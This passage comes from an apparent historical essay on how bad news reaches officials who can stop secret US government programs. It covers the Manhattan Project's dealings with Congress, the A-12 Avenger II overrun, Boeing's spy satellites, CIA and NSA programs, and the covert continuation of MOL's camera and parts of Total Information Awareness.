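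By February 1945 the Manhattan Project employed 120,000 people, and officials could no longer hide its size. Members of Congress were hearing stories from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, warned Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that members were growing impatient with the cost and the lack of official answers. Patterson had recently told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion. He refused to answer several other questions, but the subcommittee did not seem to object.

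Senator Harry Truman had been easier to put off. His committee, which investigated waste in war spending, wanted to visit the project's site near Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused. In June 1943 Truman told Stimson by telephone that if the plant had a specific purpose and Stimson thought it was all right, he didn't need to know more. Roosevelt still did not tell him about the bomb when Truman became vice president in January 1945.

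Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican, was more persistent. He often visited military sites at his own expense to look for waste. In a letter to Stimson on 23 February 1945, he said he had heard that scientists had sold the president on a plan for "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product could destroy Berlin. He threatened to oppose the funding and make his concerns public, according to the historian Wellerstein in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

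Patterson met Engel the next day with two other congressmen and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Patterson said he did not know what the work was, but that first-rate scientists and companies supported it. He also scolded Engel for dictating such a letter to a stenographer. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out how the War Department was spending public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

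The House was due to debate a spending bill the following Wednesday. The other two congressmen, who were friendlier, suggested showing Engel roughly how much had gone to land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson thought this would satisfy Engel for a while and recommended it to Stimson. With those figures, Engel could have looked for overpriced houses without learning what the factories were for. He would have been in much the same position as Robert Benson, who could judge MOL only as a duplicate of NASA's work.

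Groves recalled in Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (1965) that he and Stimson once spent an afternoon deciding how to answer Engel, including how to word a letter. Engel did not carry out his threat. He and a few colleagues later visited the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with the president's permission. Groves claimed that they were so impressed they asked whether the project needed more money, though Edmondson advises some caution with Groves's stories.

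### After the German threat faded

Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of an American mission to investigate the German program, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, according to Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. His conclusion was a reason to ask whether the United States should continue at full speed, but hardly anyone outside the project knew enough to do so.

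Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, decided that he no longer had a reason to stay. He left in December 1944 and was apparently the only scientist to quit on moral grounds. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that security officers had suspected him of planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union. He was allowed to leave but not to tell his colleagues why, so he told them he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

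His departure therefore could not start a debate at Los Alamos. He thought the others had reasons besides secrecy for staying. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and some expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers.

James Byrnes, a former senator who directed the home front for Roosevelt, told the president in a memo of 3 March 1945 that the Manhattan Project's cost was approaching $2 billion, with no definite assurance that it would produce anything. Congressional committees had so far cooperated in secret hearings and might continue to while the war lasted, but Byrnes expected a relentless investigation if the project failed. He warned that even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than admit failure, and suggested a review by a few scientists who had no connection to it.

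This was sensible advice from someone who admitted that he knew little about the work. But a review would have been hard to arrange, partly because so many of the country's leading physicists already worked on the bomb. Three years earlier, in a February 1942 letter reproduced by Wellerstein, Bush had argued for bringing in even scientists who might be security risks, because they would then be watched and bound to secrecy. He thought that if the work began to look promising, the government should eventually take in practically every American physicist who knew the subject. Such a policy protects secrets but leaves few independent experts to review the program.

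Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start the atomic work, tried to reach him again that spring by asking Albert Einstein for an introduction. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 3/25/45*, Einstein recommended Szilard to the president but admitted that he did not know what Szilard wanted to say. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before they could meet.

Truman's staff sent Szilard to Byrnes instead. Szilard later recalled that Byrnes worried about what Congress would say if the government had nothing to show for $2 billion, and that he saw this as a reason to use the bomb. In March, the fear of a later investigation had led Byrnes to suggest a review, which might have shrunk the project, but by May it apparently made him want results. An official who ends a secret program before it produces anything may have to explain why the government hid the spending.

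In July, Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, and to make the decision personally, according to *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, an essay on mistaken arms races. They also wrote that the original aim had been defense against Germany. The petition went through Army channels while Truman was in Germany for the Potsdam conference, and he apparently never saw it.

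Edward Teller, another Hungarian-born physicist, refused to sign. He wrote to Szilard that he did not think it was his place to object to how the military used the bomb, and that the only cause he felt entitled to work for was lifting the secrecy on the broad issues. He sent a copy of the letter to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos.

Critics with better access did not do much better. Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in 1944 and argued that only openness could prevent an arms race. They rejected his advice that September, and Roosevelt came away mainly worried that Bohr might alert the Soviet Union, according to Restricted Data, Wellerstein's blog. Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter also told Roosevelt he was worried about how the government would handle the secret project after the war. Roosevelt apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter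 was talking about, according to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944).

### Whether the secrecy was aimed at Congress

Wellerstein argues that, in one respect, the Manhattan Project's leaders feared Congress more than Germany. If German leaders learned about the bomb, they probably couldn't stop the Americans from building it, but members of Congress could cut off the money or force a public debate.

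Patterson's memo fits this argument. He wanted to satisfy Engel before the House debated the project's funding, but offered him only information that did not reveal the bomb. Patterson also stressed that nobody should discuss the project in public, and a speech by Engel could have informed Germany and Japan as well as Congress. The memo does not show whether he worried more about Congress finding out or about Germany and Japan finding out.

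Fear that Congress would cut off the money was probably one reason for the secrecy among several, but the evidence does not support calling it the main one. Wellerstein writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that much of the secrecy was primarily meant to keep the Germans from finding out about the project. Roosevelt had demanded "absolute secrecy" in March 1942, well before officials asked Congress for large sums. Another aim was to keep the knowledge under government control, according to a contributor to RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-11*, a scholarly discussion of Wellerstein's book. The fear of Congress may have grown as the project became larger and harder to explain.

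Secrecy also wasn't the main reason work continued after November 1944. The United States was still fighting Japan, and its leaders had considered using the bomb there long before Goudsmit reached his conclusion. Roosevelt and Bush had briefly discussed it in June 1943. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan "after mature consideration". Groves later recalled that in December, when a German offensive made Roosevelt fear a longer war, Roosevelt also asked about using it against Germany. By then he seems to have seen the bomb as a weapon to use, not only as a defense against a German bomb.

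Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, justified the work with two reasons that did not depend on a German bomb. He expected it to shorten the war and save American lives, and he thought the United States would be safer afterwards if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. By April 1945 the project had also built most of what it needed, so stopping would have saved only part of the cost.

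A better-informed Congress would probably have let the project finish. The leaders who learned about it in 1944 agreed to fund it, and Engel was mainly worried about waste. More openness might have had a greater effect on how the government used the bomb. Szilard's petition addressed that question, but the scientists who signed it could not legally take their case to Congress or the public.

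## How bad news reaches someone who can stop a secret program

The scientists' petition to Truman had to pass through the Army, which was building the bomb, and he apparently never saw it. News of rising costs or failed tests in a secret program often takes a similar route. The people who work on the program usually learn of the trouble first, and the official who could stop it may hear only what they choose to pass on. The news can also get out through a leak, an outside investigation or an insider who objects, but that doesn't necessarily end the program.

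### Warnings about the A-12 Avenger II

In 1984 the Pentagon told the Navy to develop a stealth bomber that could fly from aircraft carriers and replace the aging A-6 Intruder. The bomber, named the A-12 Avenger II and unrelated to the CIA's A-12 spy plane, was a special access program from the start. In January 1988 the Navy gave the development contract to McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, which promised eight test aircraft and a first flight in June 1990.

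According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the contract had a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion. The companies would have to pay any costs above the ceiling, so an overrun seemed a greater risk to them than to taxpayers.

This arrangement gave the companies a reason to be optimistic about the final cost. The Navy paid them up to 80 percent of their costs as the work went on, but less once the expected total passed the ceiling. Government auditors later found that the Navy had overpaid the companies by about $227 million because the companies had not used an acceptable estimate of the final cost.

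Several people saw the trouble long before Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, took it seriously. The table draws on the inspector general's report and on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991).

| Date | Who gave the warning | What they expected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | Up to $200 million over the ceiling | The program manager gave his superiors a lower figure |
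| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million over and a year late | The paper went no further after the Secretary of the Navy and the Pentagon's head of acquisition disagreed with it |
| March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | $1 billion over | Officials mentioned it to Cheney without stressing it |
| 4 May 1990 | The two companies, informally | Very likely over the ceiling | Navy managers decided not to tell the Navy's head of acquisition |
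| 1 June 1990 | The two companies, formally | Over by more than they could absorb, and a year late | The Navy and the inspector general began inquiries |

Christle's warning came out of a review of four expensive aircraft that Cheney ordered in December 1989, when the Soviet threat was shrinking. Christle ran the office that checked cost reports on large Pentagon contracts, but he had never been allowed to see the reports on the A-12. Abba (2026), who worked for Christle at the time, gives an account of the review in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*. One of their colleagues got access on 26 March 1990 and reported the same day that the contract was a disaster. Christle then compared the companies' monthly reports with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage, and reached his figure of $1 billion in a day or two.

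### What Cheney heard and what he told Congress

On 28 March, officials told Cheney that costs might exceed the ceiling by a few hundred million dollars, and on 5 April they raised the estimate to $1 billion. But John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, did not present the estimate as a serious problem, because it was very different from what the Navy and the companies were telling him.

Betti called the heads of both companies on 13 April. According to Abba, General Dynamics admitted to a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, which it said it could absorb. McDonnell Douglas expected none. Four days later Betti wrote to Cheney that the A-12 was the only one of the four aircraft with a cost or schedule risk. He passed on the companies' views but left out his own staff's estimate.

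On 26 April Cheney told Congress that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that the companies would finish development within the ceiling. He cut the planned purchase from 858 aircraft to 620 but continued to support the program.

Eight days later, the companies changed their account and told Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, the program manager, that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld wanted to brief Gerald Cann, the Navy's head of acquisition. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, did not want to take Cann a problem without a solution, because "he may give me a solution I may not like". Elberfeld then attended a meeting with Cann about buying the first production aircraft and did not mention the overrun.

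On 31 May the Navy ordered six of those aircraft for $1.198 billion, and the next day the companies gave formal notice of the overrun. The timing looks bad, though the Navy had paid only about $104 million toward production by the time the program ended.

### What the Beach inquiry found

In July 1990, Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett ordered an inquiry led by Chester Paul Beach, one of the Navy's senior lawyers. Beach concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the trouble if managers had used them properly. Analysts had read the trends correctly and reported them, but senior managers had not relied on the reports. He found that the companies should have disclosed the likely overrun during Cheney's review, and that Elberfeld had underestimated the significance of the bad figures. He also blamed two officers senior to Elberfeld, one for weak oversight and the other for failing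 to keep Cann informed.

Beach cleared Garrett and Cann, saying they had no reason to expect large further cost increases. The inspector general accepted his report as accurate. But she also wrote to Congress that Garrett had disagreed with the comptroller's warning in October 1989, so he had at least seen a forecast of a $500 million overrun. Beach was investigating a failure in the department that Garrett led, so the finding that cleared the two men was probably the one that most needed an outsider's judgment.

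Garrett censured and reassigned two officers and asked a third to retire early. Betti resigned in December, after the inspector general criticized him for accepting general assurances. Abba thought this was unfair, because Betti had done more than his predecessors to make officials pay attention to costs.

### How much the secrecy mattered

Secrecy delayed the most accurate warning. Christle's office routinely checked large contracts, but Abba writes that classification kept it from checking the A-12 contract, which was 26 months old by the time Christle saw the figures.

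It also made the warning easier to dismiss. Betti told the inspector general that Christle was very knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new to the A-12 only because he had lacked access.

There were smaller failures too. Aviation Week (1990) reported that Navy managers left out a standard performance report because the software for it was on a computer in a building without clearance. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts had to hand over their notes for a security check before leaving General Dynamics's Fort Worth plant, and one set disappeared. The company then decided the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The inspector general objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over its overseers' notes.

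But secrecy doesn't explain what happened between late March and June. By then Christle had access and could brief everyone who mattered. The comptroller's staff also knew enough to give a warning in 1989, but senior officials overruled them. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes, along with protective Navy officials, timid Pentagon staff and optimistic companies. That seems about right, although secrecy probably made the other three worse, because fewer people could contradict the optimists.

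### Why Cheney ended the A-12

Cheney met senior officials for six hours on Saturday, 5 January 1991. The A-12 was now at least $1 billion over budget, 18 months late and 8,000 pounds too heavy. Garrett wanted the government to rescue the companies. According to Cheney's spokesman, Cheney kept asking how much more money this would take, and nobody could be sure. Cheney refused the rescue, and the Navy ended the contract two days later.

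Math and Hathaway (1991), of Congress's audit office, the GAO, told Congress in *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* that the Navy had spent just under $3 billion. In another report that year, the GAO said the Navy had come to expect a total development cost of $7.5 billion, while the companies expected $5.4 billion.

Bad news caused this cancellation. Cheney had supported the A-12 until June 1990, and the main thing that changed was what he knew about it. Even in January 1991, few people expected him to cancel it, so the news didn't make the decision automatic.

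Leaks played a smaller part. Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, asked for an audit in October 1990 after reading published reports of the overrun. On 4 January, the day before Cheney's meeting, the auditors recommended ending the contract, but theirs was one of several opinions. Press coverage probably made rescuing the contract harder to defend, but Cheney had learned of the trouble from the companies' notice four months before Aspin asked for the audit.

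### Boeing's spy satellites

Officials received an alarming report about the Future Imagery Architecture, a set of new spy satellites, and kept the program going. Some satellites would take optical pictures, and smaller ones would use radar to see through cloud. The NRO gave the contract to Boeing in September 1999. Lockheed had led the work on such satellites for more than 40 years, but Boeing offered twice the performance at half the cost, according to Aviation Week's *1999*, a later look back at the contest.

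The government also left much of the supervision to Boeing. "We decided to let the rabbits mind the carrot patch," one speaker told an intelligence conference in 2008, according to SpaceNews.

In late 2002 an official panel examined the program as part of a wider study of military and intelligence satellites. Its unclassified report, the Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), called the program significantly underfunded, technically flawed and "not executable". The panel also found that some managers of space programs had avoided reporting major problems, and that others had been discouraged from reporting them.

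The panel's report was about as blunt as official reports get, but it did not recommend cancellation. The panel thought the program could continue with more money, a new schedule and another independent review. The report also said the country had no real alternative to the program's satellites, so officials had good reason to prefer fixing the program to cancelling it.

Boeing had promised the satellites for $6 billion. By December 2003 the program was more than a year late, and the Pentagon had moved $4 billion to it from other programs to pay for the repair, according to *Boeing spysat program behind schedule, over budget* (2003), a summary of a New York Times report.

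In the summer of 2005 another panel advised the Pentagon to stop the optical satellites because Boeing's design was too difficult. By September the government had spent more than $10 billion, including about $4 billion in overruns, according to industry analysts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon May Slash Boeing Contract*. An estimated 5,000 people were working on the program. John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, ended the optical part that month, before any of its satellites had flown. Boeing kept the radar satellites, and four of them were in orbit by early 2016.

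Bad news did cause this cancellation, but only after nearly three years. The figures were worse by 2005, and the second panel recommended stopping, which the first had not. Officials also planned to have Lockheed build a similar optical satellite, so they could give up Boeing's design and keep the mission.

### Whether secret programs overrun more

The A-12 and Boeing's satellites are not enough to show that secrecy makes overruns worse, and no public study seems to measure cost growth in secret and open programs separately. The Defense Science Board panel looked at both kinds of space program together and found that most could expect their costs to grow by 50 to 100 percent after the government signed the contract.

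The panel's explanation applies to both. Suppose a satellite program's most probable cost is $5 billion, which by the panel's definition means that $5 billion has an 80 percent chance of being enough. The Air Force and the NRO usually budgeted for a 50 percent chance, which would give the program about $3.75 billion. A company trying to win the contract might bid only $2.5 billion. If the budget is $3.75 billion, the cost will grow by a third. If officials adopt the winning bid as the budget, the cost will double, even if nobody makes a technical mistake.

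The panel was just as critical of SBIRS High, a publicly acknowledged missile-warning satellite program, and called it a possible case study in how not to run a space program. SBIRS High needed about $3 billion in extra money around the time Boeing's secret satellites needed $4 billion. In a separate 2003 review, the GAO found that most satellite programs it examined cost more and took longer than planned.

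Programs that aren't secret can also run for a long time after they get into trouble. In April 2026 the Pentagon cancelled OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, after 16 years, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon pulls the plug on one of the military's most troubled space* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that major weapons programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything.

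The Navy's last estimate for the A-12 was 57 percent above the contract's ceiling. Abba writes that in April 2000 the Pentagon's 115 largest contracts were together running only 5.5 percent over cost, with about 60 percent of the work done. The gap is weak evidence against secrecy, because it compares one of the worst secret programs with an average that masks the largest overruns and comes from a year when cost control had improved.

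Secrecy may still affect when people find out about an overrun, even if it has little effect on its size. Christle's late access to the A-12 is good evidence. The Boeing program is weaker evidence, because officials had the panel's findings by early 2003 and chose to continue.

### A cancellation that appeared in a company's accounts

In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Space Force had cancelled a classified military communications satellite that Northrop Grumman was developing. Bloomberg attributed the cancellation to rising costs and delays, and its sources also mentioned difficulty with the satellite's payload, the equipment that does its main job. The story relied partly on a regulatory filing, according to Task & Purpose's *Space Force cancels classified military communications satellite project*.

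Northrop's chief executive, Kathy Warden, gave investors a gentler explanation that April, saying that the government had ended the program largely because of its budget and priorities, and that the need for the program probably still existed. Government Executive (2024) reported that the company removed about $1.6 billion in expected orders from its books. Via Satellite (2024) reported that the order backlog at Northrop's space division had fallen by 10 percent since the end of 2023.

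Both explanations could be true, since a program that costs more than planned is an obvious target for cuts when money is short. Warden had a reason to avoid blaming her own company's work, and Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. Either way, the public heard only after officials had decided, so publicity cannot have ended the program.

Even so, the filing shows that bad news can get out despite secrecy rules. A publicly traded company has to report large losses, even when it can't describe the work behind them. The A-12 program had earlier produced similar evidence. In 1990 General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on it, while McDonnell Douglas, which was supposed to share profits and losses equally, reported none. Aspin noticed the difference and asked the inspector general to explain it, and she concluded that McDonnell Douglas should have reported a loss too. This kind of evidence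 is available only when a program has a large contractor with outside shareholders, and it usually arrives late.

### Timber Wind after its exposure

Timber Wind was a secret attempt to build a rocket engine powered by a nuclear reactor. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office in charge of President Reagan's missile defense plans, ran it as an unacknowledged program. The Federation of American Scientists obtained a list of the several hundred people with access. The federation regarded the program as such a clear abuse of classification that the discovery helped inspire its long-running project on government secrecy.

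After the nuclear rocket program became public in 1991, the Senate proposed a substantial increase in its funding. This suggests that secrecy was not all that protected the program, because a nuclear rocket is the sort of project that attracts opponents. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Rocket Redux*, the Pentagon had given only partial and selective briefings. A congressional committee had recently threatened to consider cutting off money for special access programs if the Pentagon did not manage them better, but the federation doubted that anyone would carry out the threat.

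The missile defense office spent $131 million on Timber Wind, according to the GAO. The Air Force then took over the work as an openly acknowledged program called Space Nuclear Thermal Propulsion. The Air Force asked for $38.9 million for fiscal year 1993 and planned to spend the same amount each year through 1996. NASA was considering the engine for space exploration but had contributed no money, and it thought an older type of nuclear engine could be ready sooner.

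So the work continued openly after the program was exposed, though some secrecy may have remained. The Federation of American Scientists' *POW/MIA Secrecy* reported traces of another secret Air Force nuclear rocket program, Lofty Thunder, which had apparently begun alongside the open one. The Air Force would neither confirm nor deny anything about it.

Officials sometimes reveal a secret program themselves because they expect publicity to help it. In 1987 Congress declared that the Pentagon could publish unclassified data on three secret programs, including the B-2 stealth bomber, without harming national security, according to the Congressional Research Service (1989). By 1989 the B-2 was in political trouble. Northrop, which built it, was praising it in television advertisements, and the company and the Pentagon were handing out photographs that they would once have kept secret. Yet many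 small suppliers still did not know which aircraft their parts were for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Led to Sticker Shock*. A program's sponsors have little reason to include bad news in disclosures like these.

### The CIA program that Panetta ended in a day

On 23 June 2009, four months after Leon Panetta became director of the CIA, people inside the agency told him about a secret program that had begun in 2001. He ended it the same day. The next day he told the House and Senate intelligence committees, which had never heard of it.

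The CIA wanted small paramilitary teams that could kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders at close range. Miller, in *Program targeted al-Qaida leaders*, reported that the program never became operational, although as recently as a year earlier CIA executives had discussed a trial deployment to see whether a team could enter hostile territory and follow a target unnoticed.

According to WBUR's *Officials* (2009), Panetta acted after learning that the program existed, that it had produced no results and that the CIA had not told Congress. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reports* says The New York Times later reported another important factor, which was the CIA's 2004 decision to hire the private security company Blackwater for parts of the work. Unnamed officials gave all of these explanations.

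Dick Cheney, vice president from 2001, told the CIA not to inform Congress about the program, according to officials quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Officials say Cheney told CIA not to discuss program*. Later CIA directors also kept quiet, reportedly because they thought the program had not developed far enough to deserve a briefing. Michael Hayden, CIA director from 2006 until early 2009, said Cheney never told him to withhold information about the program, according to KPBS (2009). Hayden was speaking only about his own time as director.

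The news led to cancellation more directly here than in any of the other cases. Panetta heard about the program and stopped it within hours, before Congress or the press could pressure him. But the program was easy to stop, because it had achieved nothing in eight years, the CIA was already attacking al-Qaeda leaders with drones, and no large workforce or factory seems to have depended on it.

Panetta was also new, which probably mattered just as much. At least some of his predecessors knew about the program and let it continue. He had not approved it or hidden it from anyone, so he could end it without admitting a mistake of his own. Mike McConnell had also been in office for only a few months when he ended what was probably the Misty successor.

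### Email records and phone records

From 2001, the NSA, the US agency that intercepts communications, collected records of Americans' emails in bulk. The records showed details such as who wrote to whom, but not what the emails said. The program ended in 2011, and the public learned about it only in 2013, when the Guardian published documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked.

Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall already knew about the bulk email records program as members of the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *Wyden, Udall Statement on the Disclosure of Bulk Email Records Collection Program*, they said they had spent much of 2011 pressing intelligence officials to show that the program was effective. The officials couldn't, and the program ended that year.

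General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, gave a different account. "We started that debate," he said in a speech quoted by the privacy website PogoWasRight. He said the agency itself decided that the program was not valuable enough against terrorism, then took this view to the administration and Congress and closed the program with their support.

The two accounts agree on why the program ended but disagree about who deserves the credit. The documents give some support to the senators' account. Officials told Congress in 2009 that the email and phone programs were "a vital capability", and in 2011 still called them "an important capability", according to a later statement by Wyden. If officials had already lost faith in the email program, they would have had little reason to describe it this way. But the documents covered both programs, and officials may mainly have been defending the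 phone one. The senators' questions probably helped to end the email program, though the public evidence doesn't show that the NSA would have kept it otherwise.

The phone program lasted much longer. Senator Ron Wyden worked for nearly ten years to expose and end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, according to his office's *Wyden Statement on End of NSA Phone Records Dragnet* (2015). He had strong evidence against it. Intelligence officials had admitted in 2009 that nobody fully understood how the program worked. They had also repeatedly given wrong information to the secret court that authorized it, as Wyden and Udall pointed out in *Wyden, Udall Statement on Intelligence Officials Lack of Understanding of Bulk Collection*. The program continued anyway, and the public learned of these failures only when the government declassified the papers after Snowden's leaks.

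The documents Snowden leaked included a court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' records. The leak led to a fierce debate in Congress, which passed the USA Freedom Act, and the NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk on 29 November 2015, according to WAMC's *NSA Ends Sept. 11th Era Surveillance Program* (2015).

In this case the leak was probably a cause of the program's end, since years of private pressure from people with clearance had failed. It still took more than two years, and it worked only because Congress then passed a law. Cleared senators may be able to end a program quietly when the agency has doubts about it, as the NSA apparently did about email records, but they also need allies without clearance when the agency wants to keep the program.

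A leak can supply those allies, but it is a poor substitute for a working official channel. It depends on one person's willingness to break the law, and that person may also reveal secrets that deserve protection. People are also more likely to care about their own phone records than about a satellite's budget. After the phone program ended, the telephone companies kept the records, and officials could still get specific ones with a court order.

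## Programs ended in public and continued in secret

The law that ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was public, so anyone could read what it still allowed. With a more secret program, officials can announce its end and continue some of the work out of public view. MOL's managers considered doing this with the station's camera long before Nixon cancelled MOL.

### An old plan for MOL's camera

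In December 1967 Robert McNamara asked the Air Force whether it could complete at least the first phase of MOL without a crew, on $400 million for fiscal year 1969. Harold Brown, the Secretary of the Air Force, asked for $600 million. He could manage with $520 million, but only if the Pentagon accepted a cost of $600 million the next year and perhaps as much again the year after. Otherwise, he wrote, the Pentagon should end MOL except for Kodak's and General Electric's work on the camera system, design a new automatic satellite, and budget about $400 million "in the black". McNamara chose the $600 million, according to the history Outzen edited.

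The idea came up again in July 1968, when Congress was looking for cuts. General Stewart told William Woodruff, a staff member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, that if MOL's budget fell to $400 million, the Air Force would have "to publicly terminate the program and continue payload development in the black". (The payload was the camera.) Congress provided $515 million, so the Air Force did not have to do this.

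At least one Senate staff member therefore knew of the option a year before the Pentagon used it. MOL's divided management also made the option practical, because officials could end the public half of the program and keep the secret half.

### What the chairmen knew and the public did not

In June 1969, Packard told the four committee chairmen in secret Department of Defense letters that work on the camera would continue covertly, like the government's other spy satellite work. He expected to save about $275 million in fiscal year 1970 and $300 million in 1971.

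The Pentagon cut its public request for MOL from $525 million to $125.3 million, which was to pay for closing the program. But Packard had also told the Air Force to put $175 million into the classified part of its budget for the camera and possibly a new spacecraft. Under that plan, more than 40 percent of the apparent saving would have gone back into secret work. The NRO redacted the $175 million from the copy of Packard's order that it released in 2015, although Outzen published the figure the same year.

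On 10 June the Air Force sent members of Congress an unclassified letter listing MOL's main contractors by state. The list, now among the Department of Defense papers, includes makers of valves, gears and batteries but not Kodak, which had 1,684 people on the program that day. Leaving Kodak out concealed who was making the camera. A member who used the list to follow the layoffs would also have missed the company whose work was supposed to continue.

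### New contracts for the same work

On 18 June, John McLucas, the NRO's director, instructed the generals in California to have the NRO's office there issue new contracts for all the camera work that was to continue. The MOL office was to completely end its contracts with Kodak and General Electric at the same moment. Where possible, the new contracts were to take over whole packages of work as described in the old ones.

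The work would also be relabeled as a numbered study within the NRO's secrecy system. The DORIAN clearance would stay in force only for the activities the MOL office was closing. McLucas wanted the two offices to choose which officers and civilians to transfer, and to time the moves so that they didn't attract attention. Kodak was to cut its workforce quickly without revealing its connection with MOL.

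McLucas wanted to save money and paperwork as well as disguise the work, and taking over a complete package of work was simpler than ending it and starting again. He planned to spend much less than Packard's $175 million, which had allowed for the possible start of a new spacecraft. The camera would get $15 million from MOL's 1970 budget for July and August, and about $60 million from the NRO's budget for the rest of the fiscal year.

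The $15 million is the most awkward part of the plan because the Pentagon told Congress that MOL's remaining public money would pay for ending the program. If McLucas's transfer went ahead, some of that money paid for continuing it instead, though the four chairmen at least knew that the camera work was going on.

Kodak's contract moved to the NRO's California office on 1 September. By the end of that month, Kodak had only 84 people assigned to MOL, but that count may not include people who had moved to the new contract.

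The need for a cover story also continued. NASA wanted to use Kodak's skill in making very large mirrors, and its associate administrator, Homer Newell, wrote to the Air Force about how to do this without exposing DORIAN. The NRO released his letter with Ford (1969), a message about disposing of MOL's equipment. Newell suggested giving Kodak contracts without competition. NASA could explain that the company had unique methods of grinding and polishing, which was probably true but would not have been the whole reason.

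### How the camera work really ended

In June 1969 officials still expected the camera to fly. Stewart wrote to General Joseph Bleymaier on 8 June that Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas would compete in secret to design an automatic spacecraft for it, with a first launch in 1973. Edwin Land's panel and some Pentagon officials had wanted to move faster by putting the camera on HEXAGON's spacecraft. Stewart objected that Lockheed's studies of this were shallow and badly underestimated the cost. His slower plan would also cost the least in 1970.

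The NRO never built the satellite. In September 1969 Major Richard Geer wrote to the head of the NRO's California office that several impressive studies had failed to justify MOL, and that he doubted they could justify any other camera as sharp. Intelligence agencies had never agreed on a list of targets that needed such pictures. The Space Review article *Exquisitely unnecessary*, which describes Geer's memo, could not establish whether officials actively studied the HEXAGON combination after 1969 or only talked about it.

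This work had ended by April 1971, when McLucas wrote that budget limits had forced the NRO to stop all efforts to build a very high-resolution camera. The NRO needed the money for a satellite that could send pictures to the ground almost immediately, which Land's panel had recommended two years earlier.

The camera work therefore lasted less than two years in secret after the public cancellation. Secrecy protected it from critics in Congress and the press, but they had not been its most dangerous opponents. It still had to compete with other satellites for the NRO's money and still faced Mayo's question about whether the extra detail was worth the cost.

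DORIAN was designed to show objects about four inches across, and the government eventually got that detail from GAMBIT-3 instead. By March 1975, GAMBIT-3's pictures had shown objects as small as 4.5 inches, and before its last flight in 1984 they reportedly showed objects smaller than four inches.

In January 1971 the NRO was considering a proposal from Aden Meinel, an astronomer at the University of Arizona, to put six of DORIAN's mirrors into an observatory. According to The Space Review's *Through the looking glass*, the university built the observatory on a mountain near Tucson and used the mirrors for nearly two decades. The Space Review's *Diamonds and DORIANS* reports that engineers later adapted the mirror technology for a new spy satellite and for the Hubble Space Telescope. In Physics Today's *The Roman Space Telescope isn't the only US observatory*, however, space historian Dwayne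 Day said that Hubble was not a direct copy of a spy satellite.

Packard announced that the entire program was over while part of it was still running. That part had ended by April 1971, but the public had no way to know either fact.

### Total Information Awareness

Unlike MOL's camera, which was secret from the start, Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a public program, and parts of it became secret after Congress shut it down.

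The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started TIA in 2002 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A retired admiral, John Poindexter, ran the office in charge. He reasoned that terrorists preparing an attack have to do ordinary things that leave records, such as applying for visas, renting cars and buying airline tickets. Software would search enormous collections of such records for suspicious patterns, and investigators would look into the people involved. Most of the records would belong to innocent people, and one of Poindexter's researchers acknowledged that the software could wrongly flag many of those people.

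After a public outcry, House and Senate negotiators agreed on 24 September 2003 to end TIA's funding and close Poindexter's office. The ban covered any successor program anywhere in the federal government, as well as TIA's individual components. Its text appears in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a study by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science.

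Congress banned TIA's components but made an exception for a program of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. Only the classified annex described this program, which might have included some of the banned components. Agencies could use its tools in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

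Other parts of TIA stayed openly at DARPA. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* lists eight of them, for which DARPA had requested $51.2 million. The eight projects covered translation, war games and early detection of disease outbreaks. All of TIA would have cost about $169 million that year.

### Where the rest of the research went

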